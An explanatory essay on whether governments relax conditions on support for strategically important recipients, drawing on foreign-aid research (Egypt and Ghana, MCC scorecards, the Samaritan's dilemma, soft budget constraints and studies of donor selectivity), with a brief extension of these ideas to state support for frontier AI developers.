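# Strategic importance versus policy conditions in the allocation of state support, from foreign aid to frontier AI developers

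## What counts as strategic importance and as policy performance

*State support* is anything of value that a government can grant or withhold, including aid, loans, contracts, subsidies, guarantees, public computing power and licences to do what the law otherwise forbids. Most of it comes with *conditions*, requirements that the recipient must meet to receive or keep the support. For example, a country may have to release political prisoners, or a firm may have to deliver a ship on time.

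*Strategic importance* is a recipient's value to the giver's security, diplomacy or economy, apart from how well it meets the conditions for support. *Policy performance* is how well the recipient meets the standards that the support officially exists to reward. Political scientists and economists have argued for decades about how much weight each carries, mostly using data on foreign aid. In a review of that literature, *The political economy of aid giving*, Baydag (2025) notes that the main theories of international relations at least agree that aid is inherently political. Whether a government keeps to its own conditions when it needs the recipient remains an open question.

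Egypt and Ghana both receive American aid. The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US aid agency, grades poorer countries each year on 22 indicators. Under its published rules, a country passes the scorecard if it passes at least 11 indicators, passes the one for personal freedom, and passes either control of corruption or government accountability. In the MCC's *2026 Country Scorebook*, Ghana passes all three tests and Egypt fails all three. Egypt passes ten indicators, one too few. It scores 14.9 on personal freedom, where the pass mark is 25 and Ghana scores 43.9. Egypt does much better than Ghana on child health, so its poor result is mostly a judgement on how it is governed.

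But Egypt receives more American aid than Ghana. Congress provided $1.5 billion for Egypt for fiscal year 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Egypt* (2026). Of this, $1.375 billion is Foreign Military Financing, grants with which Egypt buys American weapons. USAFacts' *How much foreign aid does the US provide to Ghana?* puts aid to Ghana at $211.2 million for fiscal year 2024. The comparison is rough because the years and accounts differ, but aid comes to about $13 per person for Egypt and $6 for Ghana, the poorer country. Egypt controls the Suez Canal, has kept a peace treaty with Israel since 1979 and helped to mediate the Gaza ceasefire of October 2025. Ghana matters less to Washington, though the Congressional Research Service's *Ghana* (2024) describes it as a longstanding partner in West Africa.

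The United States has also responded differently when Ghana and Egypt failed to meet conditions. In 2019 Ghana cancelled a 20-year agreement under which a private company ran its power distribution, because it doubted the company's payment guarantees. The Millennium Challenge Corporation's *MCC Statement Regarding Termination of the Private Sector Concession* (2019) describes the agreement as a "necessary condition" of an American energy programme. The agency cut $190 million from the $498 million programme, according to Bloomberg's *Ghana Loses $190 Million U.S. Grant After Canceling Power Deal*. American military aid to Egypt carries human rights conditions. In September 2024 Secretary of State Antony Blinken waived them on $225 million, and he released another $95 million after reporting progress on freeing political prisoners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Egypt*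 (2024).

American officials can reasonably reply that Egypt performs well by the standard they set. Successive administrations have justified the aid to Egypt as an investment in regional stability and in the treaty, and the treaty has held. The human rights conditions for 2026 apply to $320 million of the military aid, less than a quarter. The Biden administration and Congress did penalize Egypt, withholding or redirecting $750 million for fiscal years 2020 to 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service. In the 2024 edition of its report, the Service gave a total of $655 million for 2020 to 2022, so the amount for 2023 was apparently $95 million.

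### Choosing, sizing and enforcing

A government makes at least three separate decisions about support: who receives it, how much they receive, and how to respond when a recipient breaks a condition. Strategic importance can affect any one of these decisions without affecting the others. People who argue about "politicised" aid often mistake evidence about one decision for evidence about all three.

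*Selectivity* means choosing recipients by their past performance. The alternative is to pay for promised reforms. The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC) is selective because it grades countries on a scorecard before negotiating with them. The withheld part of Egypt's military aid is an inducement, since Congress provides the money first and asks for improvement before it is released. US law can also exclude a country whatever its score. Graphic Online's *Why Ghana has been excluded from US Millennium Challenge list for 2026* explains that Ghana could not be a candidate for MCC money in fiscal year 2026 because a US statute bars aid to countries in debt arrears until they agree a restructuring with their creditors. Both Ghana and Egypt are among the 91 candidates in the MCC's *Candidate Country Report for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Candidacy depends only on income and legal bars, and the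 MCC's board applies the performance standards afterwards.

*Enforcement* means withholding, suspending or recovering support after a recipient has breached a condition. Ghana's loss of $190 million is a clear case. The Millennium Challenge Corporation ended the funding because its chief executive formally found that Ghana had failed to adhere to its responsibilities (Millennium Challenge Corporation, 2019).

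A *waiver* is a legal power to give support even though a condition has not been met. It differs from simply not enforcing the condition, because the legislature creates the power and an official must sign the waiver. The Secretary of State may waive the conditions on aid to Egypt if the money is necessary for counterterrorism, border security or nonproliferation, or is "otherwise important to the national security interest of the United States", and must give Congress a detailed justification. The national security ground is broad enough to cover almost any important ally.

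Governments can also keep support flowing without a waiver. An official can find that the recipient has made enough progress, as Blinken did for the $95 million, or exempt a recipient from a general cut, as President Trump did when he spared military financing for Egypt and Israel from his 90-day pause in foreign aid (Sharp 2025, *Egypt*). A study that counts only waivers will miss both. The likelihood that a government will use such methods bears on whether a condition is *credible*, meaning that the giver would still want to enforce it after the recipient breached it.

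Research can appear to show different things depending on which of the three decisions it examines. Dreher, Lang and Reinsberg (2024), in *Aid effectiveness and donor motives*, survey several decades of work on aid. One study they cover found that most donors considered civil and political rights when deciding who was eligible, then often gave larger amounts to eligible countries with poor records. Those donors would seem principled to a researcher who looked only at eligibility and cynical to one who looked only at amounts, and neither researcher would learn what the donors did after a breach.

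### Measuring strategic importance

No government publishes a ranking of how much each recipient matters to it. Researchers use proxies, observable facts that ought to move with importance.

The most common measure of strategic importance is the share of a year's recorded votes in the UN General Assembly on which two countries voted alike. It covers nearly every country and changes from year to year. However, it measures agreement, which may be a result of aid. If a country votes with Washington and receives more American money, the money may have bought the votes, or it may have rewarded a friend that would have voted that way regardless.

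Using temporary membership of the UN Security Council as the measure avoids part of this problem. Ten of the Council's fifteen members serve two-year terms. A country that joins gains a vote worth courting, and the timing of its entry is plausibly unrelated to the aid it already received. Dreher and colleagues therefore regard temporary membership as a methodologically better proxy for strategic importance. However, it captures only one, short-lived kind of importance.

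Colonial ties, often measured in years of colonial rule, have the advantage that current aid cannot change them. However, they are correlated with the institutions the colonial power left behind, so a researcher may struggle to tell whether a donor is being loyal to a former colony or responding to how it is governed. Alliances and military aid measure security interests more directly, but military aid is itself a form of state support, so a study that uses it to explain total support is partly using support to explain itself. Trade with the donor measures commercial interest.

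All of these measures fit Egypt badly. Its value to Washington lies largely in the Suez Canal and its peace treaty with Israel, and neither shows in its UN votes. Some statistical studies of aid therefore give Egypt and Israel a variable of their own, which implies that the general measures fail for two of the most important recipients.

### Measuring policy performance

The World Bank's Country Policy and Institutional Assessment is a standard measure of how well poorer countries are governed. According to the World Bank's *Robust Policies for Better Public Services in Africa* (2025), it rates a country's policies and institutions from 1 to 6, with an emphasis on what the government controls. The overall score draws on sixteen criteria in four clusters: economic management, structural policies, social inclusion, and public sector management.

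This score covers only countries eligible for the Bank's fund for low-income countries, which leaves out richer recipients such as Egypt. The scores come from expert judgement and inform how the Bank allocates its own resources, according to the World Bank's *Scoring the CPIA with Publicly Available Data* (2026). A correlation between the score and World Bank lending is therefore partly built in. A country could also be rated more generously because the Bank already wants to lend to it. Researchers concerned about this can use outside ratings, such as a commercial index of the rule of law, a scale of state violence or an index of democracy.

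Trade openness, usually measured as exports plus imports as a share of national income, can be classed as either policy performance or strategic importance. Economists have long treated it as a sign of good policy because governments choose their tariffs and quotas, and MCC's scorecard includes a trade policy indicator. Dreher and colleagues discuss its link to aid under donors' commercial interests, because an open country buys more from the donor. The same figure can therefore be used to argue that donors reward merit or that they look after their exporters. *Who Gives Foreign Aid to Whom and Why?* (Alesina and Dollar, 2000) compares political and strategic considerations with need and policy performance, and the balance it finds depends in part on how such variables are classified.

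For most of MCC's indicators, a country passes by scoring above the median of its income group. A country that passed one year can therefore fail the next without performing any worse, if others in its group improve. The indicators for personal freedom, accountability and inflation have fixed thresholds instead.

### Firms, including AI developers

Studies of firms need their own measures of strategic importance and policy performance. The simplest measure of importance is a firm's rank among a government's contractors by contract value. Another is political connections, which researchers trace through campaign donations, lobbying, or former officials on the board. Both measures can differ from how much the government needs the firm. A well-connected firm may be easy to replace, and if the government spares it a penalty, favouritism explains that better than strategy does. A lack of substitutes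 comes closest to measuring strategic importance itself. If only one yard can build a submarine, barring that yard from contracts leaves the navy without a supplier.

A firm's performance is mostly its compliance record, which includes late deliveries, cost overruns, fines, fraud findings, and promised jobs that were not created. Raw counts of these failures are misleading because a firm with a thousand contracts has more chances to breach one than a firm with ten.

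A *frontier AI developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments can support such a company by buying its services, offering loans, guarantees or investment, or giving it access to public *compute*, the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, needed to train and run the models. Permission matters as much as money in this industry. Governments control who may buy the most advanced chips through *export licences*, which are permissions to send a controlled good, software or technology abroad. They can also withdraw support. In the United States, a *supply-chain-risk designation*, a finding that a supplier endangers national security, lets agencies exclude that supplier's products from their contracts. Policy performance for these developers might mean passing safety tests, protecting a model from theft or reporting incidents, but people agree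 much less on how to score any of these than on how to score inflation.

### How to read the statistical results

Much of the evidence on aid comes from regressions. A regression estimates how one quantity varies with another among cases that are alike in the other respects that the researcher has measured. A simple one for aid looks like this:

log(aid) = a + b × importance + c × performance + d × income + error

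Each row of data is one recipient in one year, and the method finds the coefficients a, b, c and d that fit the rows most closely. The coefficient b is the difference in log(aid) associated with one more unit of importance among recipients with the same performance and income.

If the explanatory variable is also a logarithm, its coefficient is the percentage change in aid that goes with a 1% increase in that variable. Dreher and colleagues cite two studies in which 1% more trade openness goes with about 0.45% more aid. On that estimate, a country twice as open as another receives about 37% more aid, since 2 to the power 0.45 is roughly 1.37. If the variable is a yes or a no, such as whether a country has a Security Council seat, a "yes" multiplies aid by e to the power b, where b is the coefficient. A coefficient of 0.46 therefore means about 58% more aid.

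The size of a coefficient depends on the units of measurement, so a larger coefficient does not necessarily mean a stronger motive. Precision also matters. An estimate of 0.45 with a standard error of 0.10 has a plausible range of about 0.25 to 0.65. With a standard error of 0.40, the range would include zero, so the data would neither establish an effect nor rule one out.

Correlations in this field mislead mainly because strategically important recipients also differ from others in other ways. Suppose a donor ignores alliances and gives $20 a head to poor countries and $10 to richer ones. If three quarters of its allies are poor, but only one quarter of other countries are, the allies will average $17.50 a head and the rest $12.50. The $5 gap looks like favouritism but arises entirely because the donor gives more to poor countries. Allies may also be better governed, in which case aid that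 rewards good governance can look like a reward for loyalty. Adding income and governance to the regression accounts only for differences that have been measured, and the coefficients can still be hard to interpret. For example, more aid to poor countries may reflect concern for the poor, or it may reflect poor governments' willingness to accept less aid in return for their cooperation.

One remedy is to add country fixed effects, which compare each country with itself over time and so remove the influence of country characteristics that don't change. Adding them made the link statistically insignificant in one of the two studies of openness, but not in the other. Dreher and colleagues observe that most of this literature still rests on conditional correlations with a small number of variables, so they avoid strong causal claims.

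A positive b, however well estimated, shows that important recipients get more, but not that the giver relaxes its conditions for them. Testing that requires adding another term to the regression, g × importance × performance. One more unit of performance then changes support by c + g × importance. A negative g means that support rises less with good performance, and falls less with bad performance, when the recipient is more important. Fewer studies estimate g than b.

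Measuring enforcement requires different data, a list of breaches and what followed each one. Such lists are hard to compile because the giver often decides what counts as a breach and can decline to find one. A recipient that expects leniency may also breach more often. A failure to punish can also result from budget inertia. Donors tend to carry last year's commitments forward, and if the budget hardly changes, aid will not fall after a crackdown in the recipient country, whether or not that country is an ally.

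There are only a handful of frontier AI developers and only a few years of decisions about them, which is too little data for statistical analysis. The evidence has to come from individual cases, interpreted in light of findings from larger samples of countries and firms.

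## Why a government may not enforce its own conditions

A government announces a condition before it knows whether the recipient will comply, and decides on the penalty afterwards. Threatening to cut off support may be sensible because the threat could prompt a reform, but if the reform doesn't happen, carrying out the threat may only do damage. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent, meaning that the plan that was best to announce is no longer the best one to follow. The Samaritan's dilemma and the soft budget constraint are two models of how governments get into this position. In a third model, aid is payment for policy concessions, and the government may never have cared much about the official condition.

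### The Samaritan's dilemma

In *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (1975, reprinted in the *Independent Review* in 2025), the economist James Buchanan analysed how compassion can weaken a helper's position. A helper who cares about a person in need may prefer to help no matter what that person does. The person knows this and has less reason to make an effort.

Suppose a donor gives 4 points to paying a recipient that reforms, 3 to paying one that doesn't, 2 to reform without payment and 1 to neither. The recipient's government would rather not reform, so it gives 4 points to aid without reform, 3 to aid with reform, 2 to neither and 1 to reform without aid. The donor prefers to pay whether the recipient reforms (4 against 2) or not (3 against 1). The recipient can therefore expect aid either way, so it doesn't reform and gets 4 points instead of 3. If it believed a threat to withhold the money, it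 would reform, because it would get 3 points for reforming and 2 for refusing. The donor ends up with 3 points instead of 4 because it cannot make the recipient believe the threat.

*When is foreign aid policy credible* (Svensson, 1997) applies this reasoning to aid. In its model, donors give partly according to how badly off the poor are, so a government that reduces poverty can expect less money. If a government improves the lives of its poor by the equivalent of $10 million and loses $6 million in aid as a result, the loss acts like a 60% tax on the improvement. A condition could solve the problem only if the donor could bind itself to pay more after good outcomes than after bad ones. Svensson's preliminary statistical work supported the predicted link between aid and effort. *The institutional economics of foreign aid* (Svensson, 2006) retells a Nuba rebel leader's account of an area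 of southern Sudan where skilled farmers had stopped farming because of food relief.

A donor that needs a regime to survive for strategic reasons faces much the same choice as one that gives out of compassion. In *Buying Influence*, Stone (2010) uses the term "compellence dilemma" for the position of donors to very fragile states, where withdrawing aid could bring down the government it is meant to support. His example is Afghanistan under Hamid Karzai, where American money fed corruption and Karzai's side committed blatant fraud in the 2009 election. The United States could hardly threaten to leave, because the purpose of the aid was to keep an allied Afghan state alive.

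Stone's study of aid from the United States, France, Britain, Germany, Japan and the European Union between 1990 and 2001 complicates the pessimistic view. The United States and France had the strongest security motives, and their aid did the most for growth in countries with capable institutions. In countries with weak institutions, American aid reduced growth. Stone's explanation is that donors can credibly threaten to withdraw support from a state that would survive without it. But capable states may also spend money better, and growth rates cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

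### The soft budget constraint

The Hungarian economist János Kornai observed around 1980 that state firms in socialist economies had little fear of bankruptcy because they expected the state to cover their losses. As a result, they paid little attention to profit. A firm in this position has a *soft budget constraint*. Most explanations for soft budget constraints were political, such as a government's wish to avoid unemployment. In *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, Dewatripont and Maskin (1995) showed that a lender with no political motive could produce the same result.

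In their model, a project costs the lender 1 unit of capital per period. Good projects finish in one period and make a profit. Poor projects take two periods, and the lender cannot tell which kind it has until it has spent the first unit. Suppose a poor project eventually returns 1.5 after the lender's monitoring costs. No lender would knowingly start it, since it costs 2. But once the first unit is spent, the lender loses 1 by stopping and only 0.5 by continuing, so it continues. The entrepreneur gains from a finished project and loses from an abandoned one, so she would never have applied if she had expected the lender to stop.

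A public-spirited lender is less likely than a profit-seeking one to stop funding a poor project. Suppose the project costs 1 in each of two periods and, if completed, returns 0.8 to the lender and gives the entrepreneur a private benefit of 0.4. A profit-seeking bank stops after the first period, because it would spend another 1 to get 0.8. A government that counts everyone's gains continues, because spending another 1 produces 1.2, even though the whole project costs 2. If the government also values the firm for national security, it is even more willing to continue. Dewatripont and Maskin note that even the threat of jail may not be credible if the lender needs the same people to finish the project, which is a problem for any government with a single supplier.

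Their solution is to split the money between two lenders. The first has no capital left for the second period, so it must persuade another lender to refinance the project. Because it then has to share the return, it monitors less carefully and the unfinished project is worth less. If this pushes the expected return below 1, nobody refinances the project, and entrepreneurs with poor projects don't seek funding in the first place. However, some slow but very profitable projects also lose their funding. A government supporting a long research programme therefore sometimes has good reason to tolerate missed deadlines.

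### Aid as payment for policy concessions

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith assume that leaders want to stay in office and depend on a *winning coalition*, the supporters whose backing keeps them in power. In *A Political Economy of Aid* (2009), they model a trade in which the recipient's leader changes a policy to suit the donor and uses the aid to compensate supporters who dislike the change. The concession might be a military base or a vote at the United Nations.

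Leaders with small coalitions can sell policy concessions for less because they have fewer essential supporters to compensate. For example, suppose a concession costs each essential supporter the equivalent of $1,000. A ruler with 1,000 such supporters needs $1 million to compensate them, while a leader who depends on a million voters needs $1 billion. Leaders with large coalitions also rely more on public goods, which are poorly suited to compensating particular people. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (2007) predicts that leaders with large coalitions are likely to give aid if they can extract valuable concessions in return. In the model, both leaders gain from the trade and the donor's citizens are no worse off, but the recipient's citizens lose.

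If a donor is paying for a base and the official condition concerns free elections, a rigged election does not breach the real bargain. Closing the base would, and the donor would then cut the aid. The donor may also have reason not to press for democracy, because a leader who answers to more people would charge more for the base. In the other two models, the giver would be better off if it could commit itself to enforcing its conditions. Here it already has what it wanted, and the people with a grievance are the recipient's citizens and any legislators who took the official condition seriously.

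### A test of whether a condition is credible

A simple comparison, meant only as an illustration, can combine the three models. After a breach, a government can provide the support anyway or withhold it.

- Paying yields S − c, where S is the recipient's strategic value and c is the cost of the transfer.
- Withholding yields a + r, where a is the net value of supporting the best alternative recipient and r is the reputation gained, meaning the better compliance the government can expect from others later.

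The condition is credible when a + r ≥ S − c. The examples below use invented numbers, with c = 20 and r = 10.

| Recipient | S | a | Paying yields | Withholding yields | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important, poor alternative | 80 | 15 | 60 | 25 | Government pays |
| Less important, poor alternative | 25 | 15 | 5 | 25 | Government withholds |
| Important, good alternative | 80 | 55 | 60 | 65 | Government withholds |

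When a is 15, the break-even point is a strategic value of 45. The government enforces its condition against recipients worth less than that and pays those worth more. The third row shows that even a very important recipient faces a credible threat if the government can get most of the same benefit elsewhere.

The test assumes that the government loses all of S when it cuts off support, which is often too pessimistic. Suppose the recipient in the first row would keep providing half its value because cooperation also suits its own interests. Withholding then yields 40 + 15 + 10 = 65, which is more than 60, so the government should enforce its conditions. The decision therefore depends on how much strategic value a cut would put at risk. A partial cut puts less at risk than a full one, which may be why the United States has repeatedly withheld part of Egypt's military aid but never all of it.

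*Reputation Concerns in Aid Conditionality* (Berlinschi, 2007) contains the closest published model to this test. Its donor deals with two recipients in turn, and the second sees how the donor treated the first. A "tough" donor prefers to punish a breach, while a "soft" donor would rather pay, because it loses b by withholding the money and regains only a by spending it elsewhere. The recipients don't know which type they face, so a soft donor can gain by acting tough. It is willing to punish the first recipient only if b − a is less than δq, where q is the probability that the second recipient is one that a threat could persuade, and δ is the weight the donor puts on the future. If b is 0.6, a is 0.3 and δ is 0.9, then b − a is 0.3, and the soft donor is willing to punish when q is 0.5 (δq = 0.45) but not when q is 0.2 (δq = 0.18). It never punishes the second recipient, because there is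 no later recipient to influence.

Reputation probably gives a government less reason to enforce conditions on its most important partners than on others. If everyone understands that Egypt is a special case, Ghana can infer very little about its own treatment from Washington's leniency toward Egypt. A government can then be lenient with a few partners and keep a reputation for strictness with the rest.

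### Agencies with their own reasons to pay

The officials who decide on a payment may also value a and r less than the government does. Svensson explained in a 2006 article that most donors commit money to a country before deciding whether to disburse it. By then the manager in charge usually has no other use for the money, so a is close to zero. Leaving funds unspent can also reduce the next year's budget. At Sida, the Swedish aid agency, many country departments paid out as much as 40% of their annual total in the last two months of the budget cycle. Only 2% of the staff interviewed there said that promotions depended on how well their past projects had done. Across some 200 economic reform programmes, Svensson found no correlation between a recipient's willingness to reform and the share of committed money it received.

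A similar problem arises with reputation. In Berlinschi's account, the country department that refuses a payment bears all the harm from the quarrel, while every department benefits from the donor's tougher image, so each department punishes too little. In the numerical example, the break-even point falls from 45 to 30 for a manager who counts a as 0. It falls further, to 21, if ten departments also share the reputation gain equally and each counts only its own tenth.

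These incentives, like budget inertia, lead to leniency even towards recipients that hardly matter to anyone's security. Berlinschi lists further explanations, including pressure from contractors and a lender's fear that a country cut off from new money will default on its old loans.

### When the recipient complies

Let V be the value of the support to the recipient, k the cost of complying and p the probability that the government enforces the condition. A recipient that complies gets V − k. A recipient that breaches keeps the support only if the government fails to enforce, so on average it gets (1 − p)V. Complying is at least as good when

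V − k ≥ (1 − p)V, which simplifies to pV ≥ k.

If the support is worth 20 and compliance costs 5, the recipient complies when it expects at least a 25% chance of enforcement. If compliance costs 12, it needs to expect at least a 60% chance. A recipient that knows it is in the first row of the table expects no enforcement and makes only the reforms it wanted anyway. But recipients are seldom so sure. If the recipient thinks there is a 30% chance that the government has found the good alternative in the third row, it will accept conditions that cost it up to 6.

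A giver can also encourage compliance by compensating the people who lose from reform. *The failure of aid and adjustment policies in sub-Saharan Africa* uses a game-theory model to predict that recipients will generally breach conditions without penalty unless someone compensates these losers or the reforms prove worthwhile. The study cites Uganda, Mauritius and Ghana as countries where compensation and consistent policies made donors' recommendations credible. This approach depends less on the giver's willingness to enforce its conditions, but it costs money, and the losers may be the officials whose corruption the condition was supposed to end.

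### Remedies and their weaknesses

**Competition among recipients.** Svensson (2003), in *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work*, proposed that donors commit money to a group of countries and divide it later according to relative performance. Instead of promising 20 to each of three countries, a donor would promise 60 to the three together. Money withheld from one then has an obvious use in another, which raises *a*. Comparison also helps the donor judge effort, because a drought or a fall in export prices that hits all three will not make one look lazy. Svensson discusses several objections, including that recipients could collude and that managers might resist losing discretion. A more basic difficulty is that strategic recipients are hard to replace, since another country may run clinics just as well but can't offer a substitute for the Suez Canal.

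Svensson and Berlinschi both recommend centralising the decision to pay, whereas Dewatripont and Maskin, who address a different problem, recommend spreading the money among several lenders. A central office considers reputation and other uses for the money, which a country manager ignores, but it also has the funds to rescue a project it has already half paid for. Centralising therefore suits an aid budget with many similar recipients better than a large investment in one firm.

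**Delegation to a stricter agent.** Svensson's 1997 paper suggests giving part of the aid budget to an international agency that is less averse to poverty than the donor, and so less tempted to pay after a breach. A government could likewise delegate to an agency that puts less weight on strategic value. If the agency valued the first recipient in the table at 40 instead of 80, it would get 20 from paying and 25 from withholding, so it would enforce the conditions. But the government would still be 35 better off if the recipient were paid, and it could press for payment if it appoints the agency's head or controls its budget. International lenders face this kind of pressure from their largest shareholders. Agencies also have their own interests. Monkam (2012), in *International donor agencies' incentive structures and foreign aid effectiveness*, examines a "Money-Moving Syndrome", in which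 internal incentives push staff to disburse.

If the recipient must deliver results before being paid, the giver has no sunk cost to protect, and doing nothing upholds the condition. But a poor country or a young firm may need the money in order to deliver, and results are hard to measure. *The Impact of Performance Intensive Policy Intervention* models performance-based aid under favourable assumptions, with the incentives of donor and recipient aligned, and still includes five sources of slippage. One is that the donor observes performance imperfectly. A government that badly wants to pay can use that uncertainty to conclude that the recipient has made enough progress. The European Commission began moving towards payment for outcomes in the late 1990s, but according to a 2004 review that Svensson cites, it still did not use indicators of final impact.

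**Automatic rules.** According to Dughera and Marciano (2025), in *Post-contractual Anarchy and the Samaritan's Dilemma*, Buchanan's recommendations included institutions that keep personal involvement out of welfare programmes. A rule that stops payment after a breach does this because it leaves officials no decision to make. Candel-Sánchez (2014), in *Incentives for Conditional Aid Effectiveness*, goes further and proposes transfers to the donor country that depend on policy, so that a lenient donor loses money. In the numerical example, a fine of 35 would be just enough to make the government enforce its condition against the important recipient. However, it is hard to see who could impose such a fine on a major power, and a legislature that writes an automatic rule can amend it or add a waiver.

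Governments also have a fair reason to avoid binding themselves. Suppose the government would gain an extra 15 if the important recipient complied. If a binding threat fails, the government must carry it out and ends up with 25 instead of 60, a loss of 35. The threat is therefore worth making only if its chance of working is above 70%. A government that doubts the chance is that high may sensibly keep a waiver, although a recipient that knows about the waiver has less reason to comply.

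## Which countries receive aid: the statistical record

Research on who receives aid usually starts from Alesina and Dollar's 2000 article. They compared political explanations, such as a colonial past and voting at the United Nations, with the recipient's poverty, democracy and openness to trade. They found that colonial past and political alliances were major determinants of aid. Policy performance mattered too, since countries that democratized received more aid, other things being equal.

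In the abstract of their 1998 working paper, Alesina and Dollar wrote that political and strategic considerations shaped the direction of aid "much more than" need and policy performance did. In the abstract of the published version, they changed this to "as much", and they called colonial past and alliances "major determinants" rather than "the major determinants". Anyone who cites the study to show that strategy outweighs merit is therefore relying on the working paper. In the published version the two matter about equally, which is still far from allocation on merit.

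The article also looks at foreign direct investment, the money that companies put into businesses abroad. Companies responded more than donors did to good policies and secure property rights. A lack of information doesn't easily explain this difference, since companies could tell which countries protected investors. But donors, unlike companies, have a reason to help people who live under bad governments.

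The averages also hide large differences between donors. *25 Years of Aid Allocation Practice* (Clist 2009) summarises Alesina and Dollar's results by naming one factor that distorted the aid of each of three donors. American aid favoured Israel and Egypt, French aid favoured former colonies, and Japanese aid favoured countries that voted with Japan at the United Nations. France and Japan gave little weight to poverty. The United States and the Nordic countries gave more to poor, democratic and open countries.

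Researchers disagree about some of these donors. *Aid Allocation and Aid Effectiveness* (Isopi and Mavrotas, 2006) reports that Alesina and Dollar studied 14 donors and found that Germany, Japan and the United States gave more to countries with better political rights. Svensson, using data for 1970 to 1994, found no such effect on the amounts these three gave. Findings on the Nordic donors are more consistent. Researchers have found that they give less to corrupt governments and do not favour political allies, possibly because they have few colonial ties to maintain.

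### Seven large donors compared

Clist's working paper covers France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States from 1982 to 2006. These seven donors made over 60% of the world's aid commitments in 2006. Clist groups the possible influences on aid allocation under poverty, population, policy and proximity. Proximity means any link between donor and recipient, including colonial history, a shared language or religion, exports and arms sales. Policy means political freedom and the absence of state violence.

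He estimates two equations for each donor. One predicts whether a country receives any aid, and the other predicts its share of the donor's budget if it does. The table gives a test statistic for each group of variables. A higher number is stronger evidence that the group has some effect, and an asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Donor | Policy: any aid? | Policy: how much? | Poverty: how much? | Proximity: how much? |
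|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 4.4 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 87.0* |
| Germany | 3.0 | 0.1 | 4.8* | 8.5 |
| Japan | 13.1* | 3.7 | 2.4 | 33.7* |
| Netherlands | 8.4* | 1.6 | 18.5* | 19.1* |
| Sweden | 15.1* | 3.2 | 7.7* | 2.5 |
| United Kingdom | 7.6* | 2.4 | 14.2* | 63.8* |
| United States | 11.9* | 2.5 | 0.8 | 323.6* |

For five of the seven donors, policy helps to predict whether a country received any aid, but it does not significantly predict how much any of them gave. Receiving some aid often did little to distinguish a country from others. Germany gave aid in 83% of the cases in the data (a case is one country in one five-year period), and Sweden did so in 44%.

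Significant policy results do not always mean that donors rewarded good government. Five donors were more likely to give to freer countries. But six donors, all except Sweden, were more likely to give to countries with more state violence, after Clist controlled for freedom, income and other factors. They may have been responding to the needs that violence creates. The test statistic measures only whether policy made a difference, not in which direction, so it cannot distinguish this response from a reward for good government.

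Among countries that received British aid, a former colony's share was higher by 0.45 of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the shares are spread on a logarithmic scale. An improvement of one standard deviation in political freedom went with an increase of only 0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The colonial effect in French aid was 0.43. Exports mattered most for Japan, where an increase of one standard deviation in exports went with an increase of 0.34 of a standard deviation in aid.

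The American figure for proximity needs more caution because it includes US military grants, which are themselves state support and have by far the largest effect of any variable in the American equation (0.67). Clist's variables explain only about 12% of the variation in the amounts Sweden gave, compared with 56% for the United States. Swedish officials evidently had some basis for their choices, but these variables capture little of it.

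### Whether donors became more selective

In the late 1990s Craig Burnside and David Dollar argued that aid worked in countries with good policies, which implied that donors should favour those countries. The end of the Cold War had also removed one reason to support badly governed allies. Researchers therefore looked for signs that donors had become more selective, and reached opposite conclusions.

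Dollar and Levin (2006), in *The Increasing Selectivity of Foreign Aid, 1984-2003*, concluded that donors had become more selective. The working-paper version covered 41 agencies and measured how closely each one's aid followed the quality of countries' institutions and policies, comparing countries with similar incomes and populations. Claessens, Cassimon and Van Campenhout (2009) also found greater selectivity, using data on 22 donors and 147 countries from 1970 to 2004.

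*Are aid agencies improving?* (Easterly, 2007) found "little or no sign of increased selectivity" on policies and institutions. Aid had become more responsive to recipients' poverty, but Clist dates that change to the 1970s, when Robert McNamara ran the World Bank. In the published version of his study, Clist (2011) called recent findings of rising selectivity "misplaced" for his seven donors. He found that differences between donors were much larger than any effect of the selectivity movement, the end of the Cold War or the war on terror.

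Much of this disagreement comes from which donors the researchers studied and how they counted them. Clist points out that the increase Dollar and Levin found came from multilateral agencies, which pool money from many governments. For bilateral donors, meaning single governments, they found no statistically significant link between aid and economic governance. Multilateral agencies made only about 14% of aid commitments in 2006. If eight agencies that each provide 2% of the world's aid become selective, and two governments that each provide 42% don't, then 80% of donors have become more selective but 84% of aid is allocated as before.

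Dollar and Levin's ranking of individual donors fits this account. According to the Center for Global Development's summary, France and the United States were among the largest donors but were not particularly selective. Japan ranked high on policy and low on poverty because it gave large amounts to Asian countries that were well governed but often not poor. A high selectivity score therefore doesn't establish a donor's motive. Japan may have been rewarding good government or supporting its trading partners in Asia.

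Researchers also disagree about what counts as good policy. Dollar and Levin used indices of the rule of law and democracy. Clist's main specification uses political freedom and state violence, partly because these data go back far enough. A defender of the donors could reasonably object that the argument for selectivity was mostly about economic management, which neither of Clist's measures captures, since a dictatorship can have low inflation and a competent finance ministry.

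Berthélemy and Tichit used a recipient's economic growth in the previous year as a measure of its policy. In data on 22 bilateral donors, they found that higher growth was followed by less aid in the 1980s and more aid in the 1990s, and concluded that donors had begun to reward good policy. Clist doubts this because growth can attract aid for other reasons. For example, a donor may want to sell to an expanding market, or may expect a growing country to be able to absorb more investment. Growth can also fall because of a drought, even if policy is good.

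The choice of years also matters. Isopi and Mavrotas studied 20 donors and 176 recipients from 1980 to 2003, using World Bank ratings of past projects' outcomes as one measure of performance. Restricting the data to 1990–2003 hardly changed their results, but in the data for 1999–2003 alone they found signs of a shift towards selectivity among a small group of donors. Averaging over a long period could hide such a recent change, although a pattern in only five years of data is also more likely to be due to chance.

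Finally, researchers have to decide how to treat the many countries that receive nothing from a given donor. An ordinary regression that includes these zeros tends to underestimate the effects. Dollar and Levin used a Tobit model, which treats a zero as a value that would have been negative if aid could be negative. This model assumes that each influence works the same way on whether a country gets aid and on how much it gets. That assumption can mislead, as with French aid. Countries with less state violence were less likely to receive French aid but received more when they did, and a Tobit model has to represent both effects with one coefficient. When Clist tested the assumptions on data from an earlier study, the Tobit model failed and his two-equation model did better.

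Once these choices are clear, the two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Some multilateral agencies probably became more selective, and a few bilateral donors may have followed around 2000. The evidence for a general change is weak among the largest donor governments, which have the most extensive strategic interests.

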